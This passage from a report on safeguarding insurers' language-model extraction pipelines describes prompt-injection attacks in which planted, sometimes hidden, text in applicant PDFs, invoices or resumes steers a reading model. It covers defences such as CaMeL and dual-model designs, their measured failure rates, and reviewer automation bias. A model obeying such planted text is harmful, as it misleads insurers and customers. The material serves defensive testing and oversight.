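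The tester can check marking by running the same planted files with and without the markers. The set should also include an adjuster's genuine correction, which the model should still follow.

### Fixed answers and source passages

A fixed answer list that includes "not stated" reduces invented values, although some models guess anyway. It also keeps planted text from reaching other models. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) recommends checking the output of any model that reads untrusted text before another model sees it, for instance by accepting only a number. A model that can return only a year can't pass on an instruction, but the year can still be wrong.

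Lists of permitted values cost little to run, but they lose detail, such as a surveyor's estimate of a roof's age. To test a list, the insurer can start with files that omit the answer, then use files with planted text asking for a value outside the list. The software should reject every such value. The insurer can then try planted text that asks for a permitted value, which the list can't stop.

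Storing the source passage with each extracted value makes invented values easier to find, but the passage can also carry a planted instruction to the next model. The pipeline can avoid this by storing the passage's page and position instead of its words, and showing the reviewer that part of the rendered page. If the passage is hidden text, the reviewer will see blank space there.

The pipeline should also record who wrote the passage. Under the bakery's field definition, only someone who inspected the annex can establish that it has sprinklers, so a quotation from the broker's cover note should fail this check. The check would not catch a forged sentence in the inspector's report.

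Someone has to check that each passage supports its value, and a second model may do this badly. *Expediting data extraction using a large language model (LLM)* (2025) reports a test in which a language model checked data from ten publications after errors had been planted in it. The model approved nine of ten wrong publication dates. It also missed all 40 cells filled by swapping rows or columns, and cited page numbers as support for them. The test covered one model and a small set of data, but swapped rows resemble a payment recorded against the wrong loss, so an insurer should include such errors when it tests a checker.

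Omissions remain too, because a fire claim missing from the output has no passage to check.

### Records the applicant did not write

Barach treats a visible false claim as a problem of verification, since a model that reads the claim as data is doing exactly what the designer intended. Verification means looking outside the file. For the bakery, the insurer might use these records:

| Field | Possible record | What may remain uncertain |
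|---|---|---|
| Annex sprinklers | Fire-protection permit, or the $150 visit | A permit may not show whether the system still works |
| Roof year | Aerial photographs from different years | A new surface may not mean a full replacement |
| Electrical panel year | Electrical permit | Old work may have no surviving record |
| Prior water losses | Shared claims database, or the previous insurer's own file | Some insurers may not report to the database |

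A record used to check a document has to be independent of that document. A data company's building profile may repeat what the owner wrote on an earlier application. The insurer's own summary from last year isn't independent either if it came from the same inspection report.

A missing record also needs careful treatment. Suppose 100 submissions claim sprinklers in an annex that the insurer hasn't verified, and 80 of the claims are true. Suppose also that the permit register lists 70% of real sprinkler systems and wrongly lists 1% of buildings that have none. About 56 submissions would have a matching permit, and 99.6% of those claims would be true, which is above the 97.5% certainty the insurer needs to give a $6,000 discount without a visit.

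Of the 44 or so claims without a permit, about 55% would still be true, so refusing the discount would be unfair to many honest owners. Visiting those buildings would cost about $6,600, and undeserved discounts based on wrong permits would add an expected $1,200. Visiting all 100 buildings would cost $15,000, so searching for permits first saves money if each search costs less than about $72.

An insurer can replace these invented rates with measured ones by searching for permits on buildings that its surveyors have recently visited. It should count wrong matches separately from missing records, because a permit for the building next door could appear to confirm a false claim.

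### Keeping the reading model away from payments and records

A model that reads a contractor's invoice doesn't need the ability to pay it. David C relays the rule that a model processing text from an outside party should have only that party's privileges. A contractor can't change the insurer's claim record, so the model reading the contractor's email shouldn't be able to either.

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe six designs that apply the same principle. In the simplest, a model chooses from a list of approved actions and never receives their results. Another fixes the sequence of actions before any model reads an outside document. A third sends each document to a separate model without tools, then checks the results and combines them, so an instruction in one document can't affect how another is read.

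The "dual LLM" design uses one model to plan and another to read. The planning model can use tools but sees only a label for each value, such as "invoice total", while ordinary software holds the value itself. In a related design, a model writes a complete program before the reading starts. Another design removes the user's request from the prompt once the request has served its purpose, so it can't influence the final reply.

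The paper also describes what these designs leave open. In its resume-screening example, a separate model reads each resume and fills in fields such as years of experience. An instruction planted in one resume can't lower another candidate's score, but it can make the model overstate the years of experience of the candidate who planted it. The bakery's hidden sentence would work the same way.

The best-known system of this type is CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues at Google and ETH Zurich introduced in 2025. *CaMeLoT* (2026) explains how it works:

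- A planning model receives only the trusted request and writes a short program.
- A reading model without tools extracts values from the documents.
- Ordinary software runs the program and tags each value with its source and with who may see it.
- Before each action, a policy checks the tags and allows or blocks it.

An insurer could use the tags to connect extraction with verification. For example, a rule could block the sprinkler discount whenever the only source for "yes" is a file the applicant forwarded. The model could still misread the report, but that alone wouldn't change the premium.

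Evaluations differ on how much useful work CaMeL prevents. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) calls the loss "comparatively modest" and predicts that it will shrink as models get better at planning. In Chang and colleagues' test, one of the 40 rewritten attacks succeeded against CaMeL, the best result of any defence, but the system completed 27.5% of its legitimate tasks. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) also reports that completed work fell sharply with the policies switched on, although the policies blocked every attack. With the policies off, 138 of 141 attacks in one category succeeded on one model. Separating the two models was therefore not enough without rules about the data, a limit that *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) also describes.

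These tests used general assistants that have to plan each new task. An extraction pipeline follows the same steps for every file, so its developers can write the program once and leave out the planning model. This would probably avoid much of the loss of usefulness seen in the tests. It would also avoid some of the difficulty of checking plans that a model writes in Python, which *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) identifies as a weakness.

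A system is harder to protect when it is supposed to act on a document's requests, such as a claims agent told to pay the amount on an invoice. *The LLMbda Calculus* found that four independent systems of this type all struggled with a small group of similar cases, including a payment directed by a document, and suggests that this is a limit of the whole approach. Knowing from the tags where the amount came from doesn't establish whether the contractor did the work.

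The insurer can test the limits it sets on what the model can do without inventing a successful attack. In a test copy of the system, the tester replaces the reading model with a program that always returns the most harmful permitted answers. The design has contained the problem if the worst result is a discount that waits for approval, but not if the system issues a payment.

### How well people catch errors

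Most insurers' designs end with a human reviewer, and much of the evidence on such reviewers comes from medicine. PCMedProject's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* summarises a simulation in which 20 physicians reviewed 18 AI-drafted replies to patients. Four drafts contained errors, and at least 13 physicians missed each one. epocrates' *AI tools help draft patient messages but may introduce critical errors* (2025) reports that the physicians sent 35% to 45% of the faulty drafts unedited, and that 75% of participants considered the drafts safe. All but one physician sent at least one reply containing an error, according to Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages*.

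Experience makes reviewers less likely to be misled by wrong AI suggestions, but it doesn't fully protect them. *Augmentation or erosion?* reports an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read mammograms alongside suggestions they believed came from an AI product. The first ten suggestions were always correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the rest. When later suggestions were wrong rather than right, the share of correct ratings fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced readers and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones.

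Human review worked much better in other studies. *For the record* reports that human review reduced clinically significant errors in speech-recognition notes from 63.6% to 7.8%. In *Large Language Model Assistant for Emergency Department Discharge Documentation*, an audit of 50 drafts found one invented statement, about a splint and dressing that nobody had applied. All but the least experienced of the six physicians removed it.

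If an insurer has 10,000 files and 200 contain an error, at least 130 errors will remain if reviewers do as badly as the physicians answering messages. About 25 will remain if they do as well as the people correcting speech-recognition notes. These medical tasks are too different from reviewing property surveys to show which figure is closer to what an insurer should expect.

How the insurer presents the task probably affects how much people rely on the machine's output. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) finds that automation bias, the tendency to rely on that output too much, seems to vary with the task, the interface and the person's accountability. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) cites research showing that people rely on the machine less when its answer is easy to check, or when they have to decide before seeing it. According to *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*,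 written explanations don't consistently reduce the bias and can increase trust in wrong advice.

For the annex field, the reviewer could therefore read the relevant pages and enter "yes", "no" or "unknown" before the model's answer appears. This takes longer than approving a summary, so the insurer might reserve it for fields that substantially affect the premium. Omissions need a different check, because a reviewer who sees only the cited passages won't find the oven fire if the model left it out. *For the record* also notes that missing facts may be particularly hard to spot.

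An insurer can measure how well its reviewers catch errors by adding known errors to copies of past files and mixing the copies into the review queue. The errors should include invented values, omissions and planted text, and the insurer should calculate a separate catch rate for each type. The errors shouldn't be much more common than in live work, or reviewers may become unusually alert.

### Whether human review makes the risk acceptable

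Supporters of human review can point out that people working without a model also make mistakes. In the emergency department study, 58% of the notes that physicians wrote by hand left out the same items as the model, which suggests that many of those items weren't important. Insurers have always accepted some misread reports, and a reviewer with the original file can notice a contradiction that the field definitions don't cover. Allianz and Swiss Re both leave many claims decisions to handlers for these reasons.

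Critics doubt that the reviewer is a separate check in practice. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues warn that tired or overloaded people may approve unsafe actions, and that asking for confirmation too often removes much of the benefit of automation. An attacker can also choose planted text that looks convincing to a reviewer, whereas a clerk's misreading is usually an accident. If the review screen shows only the summary, the reviewer may be approving the attacker's version of the facts.

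People who disagree about human review often have different kinds of review in mind. A reviewer who opens the rendered page, has time to read it and can answer "unknown" is a real safeguard against invented values and hidden text. The evidence is too weak to justify the same confidence in a reviewer who approves a finished summary. Neither reviewer can tell from the file alone that a well-written inspection report is false. For fields where mistakes are expensive, human review makes that risk acceptable only if the reviewer can also check an outside record.

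### Matching safeguards to failures

An insurer can choose safeguards field by field. For the panel year, letting the model answer "not stated" and checking the source passage address the most likely error with little effort. For the annex field, the insurer also needs a permit or a visit, because $6,000 a year depends on the answer and the owner benefits from a false one. The table assumes that each safeguard works alone and that the insurer has set it up properly.

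| Safeguard | Invented value | Omission | Hidden order | Hidden false fact | Visible false fact |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading only the visible page | No help | No help | Removes most | Removes most | No help |
| Injection filter | No help | No help | Catches some | Catches some, if it looks for hidden text | No help |
| Marking text as data | No help | No help | Helps on some models | No help | No help |
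| Fixed answers with "not stated" | Reduces guessing | No help | Blocks answers outside the list | No help | No help |
| Source passage, checked on the page | Catches most | No help | Catches values with no visible support | Catches most | Catches only claims from the wrong author |
| Independent record | Catches it if a record exists | Catches it if a record exists | Catches a false value if a record exists | Catches it if a record exists | Catches it if a record exists |
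| No power to send, pay or change records | Limits the damage | Limits the damage | Prevents direct actions | Limits the damage | Limits the damage |
| Human review of the page | Catches some | Catches few | Catches some wrong values | Catches some | Catches few |

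## Checking the system in use and showing the evidence to supervisors

These safeguards can stop working after launch, even if the insurer sets them up well. The vendor may replace the model, an inspection firm may redesign its reports, or a broker may find a way to hide instructions that nobody tested. The insurer therefore has to keep measuring errors in live files and keep records that let it trace each error to its cause.

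### What to keep for each decision

Suppose the bakery's annex burns down, and the insurer learns that it gave a sprinkler discount for a building without sprinklers. These records would help it find out why:

| Record | What it can show |
|---|---|
| Original file, unaltered | What a person would have seen, and whether the PDF contained hidden text |
| Extracted text | Whether the error arose before the text reached the model |
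| Model version, and the service that ran it | Which other decisions the same model affected |
| Prompt, field definitions and permitted values | Whether the model could have answered "unknown" |
| The model's reply for each document | Whether the error arose when the pipeline combined documents |
| Source passage, by page and position | Which words the model cited, and whether they support the value |
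| Reviewer's entry and final decision | Whether a person checked the value or changed it |

Rerunning the file can't replace these records, because the vendor may have withdrawn the old model. If a prompt introduced in March caused the error, staff can also use the records to list every "yes" that the prompt produced for an annex and check those files first.

US state regulators are interested in such records too. PYMNTS's *Insurance Regulators Get Schooled on AI Governance* reports that they look at change histories and at whether a company can audit and explain an outcome that AI produced. Claim files contain medical and financial details, so the saved copies need the same access limits as the originals. The insurer shouldn't delete the copies while a customer can still dispute the decision.

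### How many live files to review

Each month, someone should read a random sample of live files in full and fill in the fields before seeing the model's answers. If a share p of all files contain a serious error, the chance that a sample of n files includes at least one of them is

1 − (1 − p)^n

Reviewers also miss some errors. The last column assumes they notice 70% of the errors in what they review, so they would measure a 1% error rate as 0.7%.

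| Files reviewed | Chance of finding an error if reviewers notice all of them | Chance if they notice 70% |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 39.5% | 29.6% |
| 200 | 86.6% | 75.5% |
| 300 | 95.1% | 87.8% |

Finding no errors in a sample of 50 files is weak evidence that the system is working properly. Suppose the insurer receives 2,000 files a month, and a new fault causes serious errors in 1% of them. Even if reviewers check 50 files a month and catch every error in them, there is a 22% chance that they find none in the first three months. By then, the fault would have affected about 60 files.

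Finding an error also gives only a rough estimate of the error rate. Two serious errors in 200 files suggest a rate of 1%, but the true rate could plausibly be between 0.3% and 3.6%.

The insurer needs a second sample for fields where mistakes are expensive, as it did in testing before launch. Suppose 60 of the month's 2,000 files receive the sprinkler discount and three of those discounts are wrong. A random sample of 200 files has only a 27% chance of including any of the three. Reviewing all 60 would take about ten hours at ten minutes each, and could stop $18,000 a year in undeserved discounts.

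This second sample should also include refused claims, large payments, and values supported only by a document from the person who benefits. Its results need to stay separate from those of the random sample.

### Known test files and signs of change

The insurer can also run test files with known answers through the live pipeline every day. A few should omit important facts or contain planted text. If the answers suddenly change, the vendor may have updated the model without telling anyone. The software must stop the test files before they create a policy, a payment or an accounting entry. Staff should replace some of the files regularly so that developers don't tune the prompt to them. At Tran and colleagues' upper figure of $0.20 per claim, running 40 files would cost $8 a day.

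Some warning signs can be detected without knowing the correct answers. Suppose the pipeline processes 2,000 files a month and has been answering "not stated" for the electrical panel's age in 60% of them, and the share drops to 45%. Random variation would normally change the share by only two or three percentage points. Either the reports have begun to include the panel's age more often, or the model has begun to guess. Reading a few dozen of the files should show which.

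Different changes call for different tests:

| What changed | Tests to repeat |
|---|---|
| Model, or the service that runs it | All of them, including the confidence thresholds for automatic acceptance |
| Prompt or field definition | The fixed set for every field, because a change to one field can affect others |
| PDF or character-recognition software | Native, scanned and very long files, with and without hidden text |
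| Document mix, such as a new inspection firm | A newly labelled sample of the new documents |
| What the pipeline may do without approval | The test that feeds it the most harmful permitted answers |
| Nothing the insurer knows of | Planted-text tests on a regular schedule, because attackers change their methods |

The fixed set contains none of the new documents, so it is of little use when the document mix changes. The insurer could have people check every file from a new inspection firm until they have labelled enough to measure the error rate.

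### Turning one failure into many tests

Suppose a reviewer finds that the pipeline reported sprinklers in an annex although the inspector wrote that the door was locked. If the tester added only that file to the fixed test set, the developers could correct the error for that file's exact wording without correcting the underlying fault.

A set of related tests is harder to pass by accident than a single test. The tester could reword the sentence about the door, move it to another page, scan the report, or make the main building the one that the inspector couldn't enter. At least one version should describe an annex where the inspector did see sprinklers, so that a pipeline that always answers "unknown" fails. The developers can use half of the tests to fix the fault, and the tester keeps the other half to check the fix.

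Staff should also search past decisions for the same pattern. Correcting the prompt does not fix records that are already wrong, and some of the affected customers may be paying too much.

### When the work goes back to people

The insurer should decide before launch which results would make it stop using the pipeline for a field. After a bad result, the staff who built the system will be tempted to explain the result away, and those who never wanted the system may overreact to one mistake.

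People could take over a field when the monthly sample of 200 contains two or more serious errors. If the true error rate is an acceptable 0.2%, this rule gives a false alarm in about 6% of months. It triggers in about 60% of months if the true rate is 1%, and in 91% if it is 2%. A rule that triggers after a single error would give a false alarm in a third of months at the 0.2% rate, and staff would probably start to ignore it.

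Planted text needs a stricter rule, because whoever planted it can use it again. One confirmed case of planted text changing a decision is enough reason to stop automatic decisions on that field until the insurer has tested a fix.

These rules work only if people are available to take over. Reading 2,000 files a month at ten minutes each takes about 333 hours, roughly the work of two full-time employees. An insurer that has cut those jobs may feel forced to leave a faulty pipeline running.

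### Why complaints give a lopsided picture

Suppose the pipeline causes 50 wrongful refusals and 50 undeserved discounts in a year. If 40% of the wrongly refused customers complain and 1% of those given undeserved discounts report the mistake, the insurer will learn of 20 refusals and probably no more than one discount. From these reports, it could conclude that nearly all the errors hurt customers, although only half of them did.

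Acting on complaints alone could make the system worse. Developers might loosen the prompt so that the model accepts weaker evidence of sprinklers. Complaints would then fall, which would look like an improvement, but undeserved discounts would increase and the pipeline would be easier to deceive.

Complaints and appeals are still valuable evidence of wrongful refusals, because customers know things that aren't in the file. But they miss many smaller injustices. If a model records "slight staining" as water damage and the bakery's premium goes up by $200, the owner may never learn why. Staff can link each complaint to the field that led to the decision, then use the audit samples to look for the same error among customers who didn't complain.

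### What US supervisors ask for

In the United States, the states regulate insurance and coordinate through the National Association of Insurance Commissioners (NAIC). Its model bulletin of December 2023 explains how existing law applies to AI and sets out general duties for insurers. Carrier Management (2023) reports that the bulletin directs insurers to ensure that decisions made or supported by AI are accurate and comply with unfair trade practice laws, and describes the documents a regulator may request. Roughly half the states have adopted the bulletin, according to Mondaq's *AI Regulation in Insurance*.

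The NAIC then wrote a questionnaire, first named the AI Systems Evaluation Tool, to help examiners check what insurers do in practice. Twelve states began piloting it in March 2026. They have used it in market conduct and financial examinations and for general inquiries (NAIC, 2026). The NAIC released Version 5.0, the *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Risk Evaluation Supplement*, for comment on 31 August.

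Version 5.0 asks for each high-risk model's version number, its limitations and the date of its last test. It also asks how the insurer tests outputs for accuracy and drift (a decline in performance as conditions change). It doesn't mention hallucination, prompt injection or adversarial testing. An insurer could therefore answer the accuracy question with one average score, without reporting how often its model invents a value.

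The wording leaves other gaps for extraction pipelines. Insurers set their own criteria for which models are high-risk. The text also separates systems that automate or advise on decisions from "support" systems, which only supply information. An insurer might classify extraction as support, even though the bakery's sprinkler field triggers a discount automatically. The questions focus on consumer harm and material financial effects, so a mistaken $6,000 discount may never come up unless there are many like it.

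Version 7.0 is more specific about monitoring. Legal 500's *NAIC Releases Version 7.0 Of Its AI Risk Evaluation Supplement* (2026) describes new questions on whether validation is independent of development and which changes trigger approval, retesting or closer monitoring. Legal 500's account doesn't mention hallucination, prompt injection or adversarial testing either. The NAIC planned to consider adopting Version 7.0 at its 14–17 November 2026 meeting, so an insurer preparing for an examination should confirm what the NAIC decided.

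The same evidence that helps an insurer run the pipeline can answer most of these questions:

| What examiners may ask | Evidence the insurer could show |
|---|---|
| How did you test accuracy, and when? | Dated error rates for each field, with invented values counted separately |
| How do you find and resolve errors? | Audit results, the failure log and the tests built from each failure |
| Do you track complaints caused by AI? | Complaints linked to the field and model version involved |
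| Did you reduce staff when you introduced the system? | Staffing figures, and a plan for returning the work to people |
| What changes lead to retesting? | The list of triggers, with the results after each change |
| Does human review work? | Override and escalation rates, with the share of deliberately inserted errors that reviewers caught |

The last answer needs both the share of the model's values that reviewers change and the share of inserted errors that they catch. If reviewers change only 1% of the values, the model may be very accurate or the reviewers may be approving everything. The second figure helps distinguish the two. Legal 500 also reports that the questionnaire asks for documents alongside its questions so that examiners can check management's claims.

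State rules may change again soon. California's insurance department is running a survey on the responsible use of AI and has scheduled a public workshop for 15 December 2026, according to NewsBreak's *California Insurance Commissioner Lara Launches Statewide Effort to Establish Consumer Safeguards*.

### How the EU rules treat extraction

The EU's AI Act of 2024 classes AI systems as high-risk if they assess risk or set prices for individuals' life or health insurance. That category doesn't include property cover or claims handling, so the bakery's pipeline falls outside it. It is less clear whether a system that extracts diagnoses from medical records to set someone's life insurance premium is high-risk. The Act exempts some narrow procedural tasks, such as turning unstructured data into structured data, but it doesn't exempt systems that profile individuals.

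The Act requires high-risk systems to be appropriately accurate and, where appropriate, protected against inputs designed to make a model err. Planted text can fairly be described as such an input, although the Act doesn't use the terms "hallucination" or "prompt injection". The Act also requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to do adversarial testing, but an insurer doesn't take on that duty merely by using such a model.

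An amendment that entered into force on 27 July 2026 postponed the high-risk duties, as the National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). They now start on 2 December 2027 for uses such as life and health insurance pricing, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own EU safety rules.

EIOPA's August 2025 opinion on AI governance covers insurers' AI systems that are neither prohibited nor high-risk under the Act, which would include the bakery's pipeline. It explains how existing insurance law applies to these systems, under general headings such as record keeping, human oversight, accuracy and cybersecurity. An insurer following it would still have to decide how to test for invented values and planted text.

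It is also unclear how these rules will fit together. In an April 2026 letter, EIOPA warned that the AI Act could overlap or conflict with existing insurance and digital security rules, according to Dillon Eustace's *Insurance Quarterly Legal and Regulatory Update* (2026). EIOPA also warned that supervision could become inconsistent if countries assign it to authorities other than their existing supervisors.

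### When a vendor supplies the model

Buying a model doesn't transfer the insurer's legal duties to the vendor. The NAIC said in a March 2026 brief, quoted in Mondaq's *NAIC Intensifies AI Regulatory Focus*, that state insurance law applies whether a person, an algorithm or an outside vendor makes the decision. Mondaq's *NAIC Summer Meeting Sharpens Focus On AI, Data, And Technology Governance* reports that a presentation to regulators listed dependence on third parties, including whether the insurer can test, challenge and override the system, as one measure of risk.

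A vendor's score may come from other kinds of documents and a different model version, so the insurer needs its own test results on its own documents. For third-party models, version 7.0 lets examiners ask how the insurer gets enough evidence to monitor the risk and how it learns of material changes or incidents.

Much of this depends on the insurer's contract with the vendor. It should require the vendor to announce changes to the model, prompt or PDF software in advance, and let the insurer test the new version before it handles live files. The insurer also needs access to the extracted text and the model's replies, quick notice of incidents, and help during an examination. If the vendor's product runs on another company's model, the contract should cover changes to that model too.

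Vendors may resist some of these terms. Under the NAIC's July 2023 draft of the bulletin, regulators could ask for vendor contracts, due diligence material and audits. Insurance Journal's *NAIC Releases Highly Anticipated Draft Model Bulletin on Insurers’ AI Use* (2023) reported that one sticking point was the expectation that vendors would accept inspection by 50 state insurance departments. If a vendor won't allow independent testing, the insurer can still use the product for work that a person fully checks, but has little basis for letting it make decisions alone.

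The same problem arises when another firm does the insurer's work. Mondaq's *AI Regulation in Insurance* notes that the NAIC questionnaire may indirectly reach managing general agents, which underwrite on an insurer's behalf, and third-party administrators, which often handle claims. Unless the insurer asks, it may not know that such a firm uses a language model.

### A claim refused on an invented fact

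Suppose a sprinkler pipe bursts in the bakery's main building and causes $30,000 of damage. The inspector had written "No corrosion on sprinkler pipes", but the model lost the "no" and recorded the pipes as corroded. The insurer refuses the claim because it believes the owner neglected the pipes.

If the policy covers the damage, the insurer still owes the $30,000, whatever caused the error. The insurer may also have broken state laws on unfair claims settlement. Version 5.0 of the questionnaire asks insurers to consider those laws when they review a model, and asks whether the model has led to fines, restitution or other regulatory action. In many US states, the owner could also sue for bad faith, and the court could award more than the value of the claim.

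A bad-faith case often depends on whether the insurer had a reasonable basis for refusing the claim. One misreading isn't necessarily bad faith, particularly if the insurer corrects it quickly. But this insurer had the inspector's sentence in its own file, and it would be hard to defend a refusal if nobody had opened the report. The defence would be even weaker if earlier audits had found the same error and the insurer had left the pipeline running. The insurer might recover some of the cost from the vendor, depending on the contract, but the bakery doesn't have to wait for that dispute to end.

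Before refusing a claim, the insurer should have a person find the passage on the rendered page that states the decisive fact, and quote it in the letter to the customer with the name of the document. If the model invented the fact, there will be no passage to quote. In the bakery's case, the handler would have to quote "No corrosion on sprinkler pipes", which does not support a refusal.
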